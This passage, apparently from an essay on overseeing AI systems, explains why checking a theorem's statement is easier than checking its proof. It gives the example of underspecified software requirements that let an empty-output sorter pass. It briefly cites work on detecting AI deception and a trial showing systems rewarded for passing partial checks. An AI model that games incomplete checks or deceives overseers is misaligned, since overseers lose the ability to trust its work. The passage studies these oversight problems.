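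Supervisors are much better suited to checking a theorem's statement and definitions than its proof. The statement and definitions are far shorter, several specialists can read them without hurrying, and they can test the definitions on examples they already understand. Checking them still takes competence, and it takes more as the subject becomes less familiar. If an AI system invented a new branch of mathematics and proved a theorem in it, the proof might be beyond doubt even though nobody was sure what the theorem was about.

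The same division of labour works for some software. A computer can check a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, but a program that always returns an empty list would also pass, because the person who wrote the requirement forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. Mistakes like this are easy to see in a two-line requirement but much harder to see in one that covers a bank's payment system.

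Most of the work overseers judge can't be checked against such a requirement. Xu and colleagues cite detecting subtle deception and assessing the long-term effects of an AI system's actions as tasks without clear, verifiable solutions. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a shared folder has a fairly clear idea of what would be a disaster, but has never written it down in a form a computer could test. Designers can automate parts of the check, for instance by forbidding the agent to delete anything without a backup. But the programming trial by Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed that designers have to be careful about rewarding a system for passing partial checks.
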